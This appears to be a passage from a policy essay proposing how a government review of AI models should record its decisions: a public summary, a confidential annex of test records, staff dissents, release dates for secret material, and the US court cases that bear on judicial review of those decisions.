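A confidential annex would contain the full test records, the successful prompts and the developer's secret information. Each numbered finding in the summary should cite the part of the annex that supports it. An inspector or a judge could then check quickly whether officials had described the evidence fairly.

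Any tester who disagreed with the conclusion should be able to add up to two pages explaining why, and managers should not be allowed to edit those pages. Without a written dissent, a decision that half the team opposed could look unanimous. Regulators may dislike this, because a company's lawyers will quote the dissent in court. Some testers may also stay silent to protect their careers, so the law should let them withhold their names from the public version.

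Finally, passages kept secret should have a release date. Attack methods could become public after 90 days, and trade secrets after two years, unless an official gave written reasons for an extension. But biological details should stay secret unless an annual check finds them safe to publish, because with automatic release, an official who forgot to file an extension could let instructions for a weapon go online.

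The table gives rough estimates for a 30-day review. They assume that testers keep orderly records as they work.

| Part | Time added before the decision | How it helps a court |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | One day | Fixes the reasons that officials must defend |
| Confidential annex | One day | Lets a judge check those reasons against the evidence |
| Staff dissent | None, if testers write it while officials draft the summary | Shows the judge where the evidence may be weak |
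| Release date | None; perhaps two days' work later | Lets lawyers in later cases check for inconsistent treatment |

The schedule should include these two days from the start. If testers keep experimenting until the last evening, officials will have to rush the written reasons, and a similar last-minute rush may have harmed FDA reviews. In an emergency, the government could suspend a model with one page of reasons and complete the full document within a week.

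The public summary matters most in court. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), judges assess an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers can't substitute better ones later. The annex and dissent make false reasons easier to detect. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's records pointed to a different one.

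A case can be fair even when some of the evidence is secret. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that a company forced to sell its wind farms on security grounds should first have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. A judge can read classified material privately. A developer could also read most of the annex privately, since much of it would concern its own model, but it might never see intelligence about who was trying to steal that model. The judge would then have to test that part of the case without the developer's help.

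A public hearing on each model, with 15 days' notice and a day for the meeting, would take up more than half of a 30-day review, and the developer would have to discuss an unreleased product in front of its competitors. The reviewer should instead hold public hearings on its tests, thresholds and standards once or twice a year, when no launch is pending. For each model, it could give the developer two days to answer the draft findings in writing while testers finish their work.
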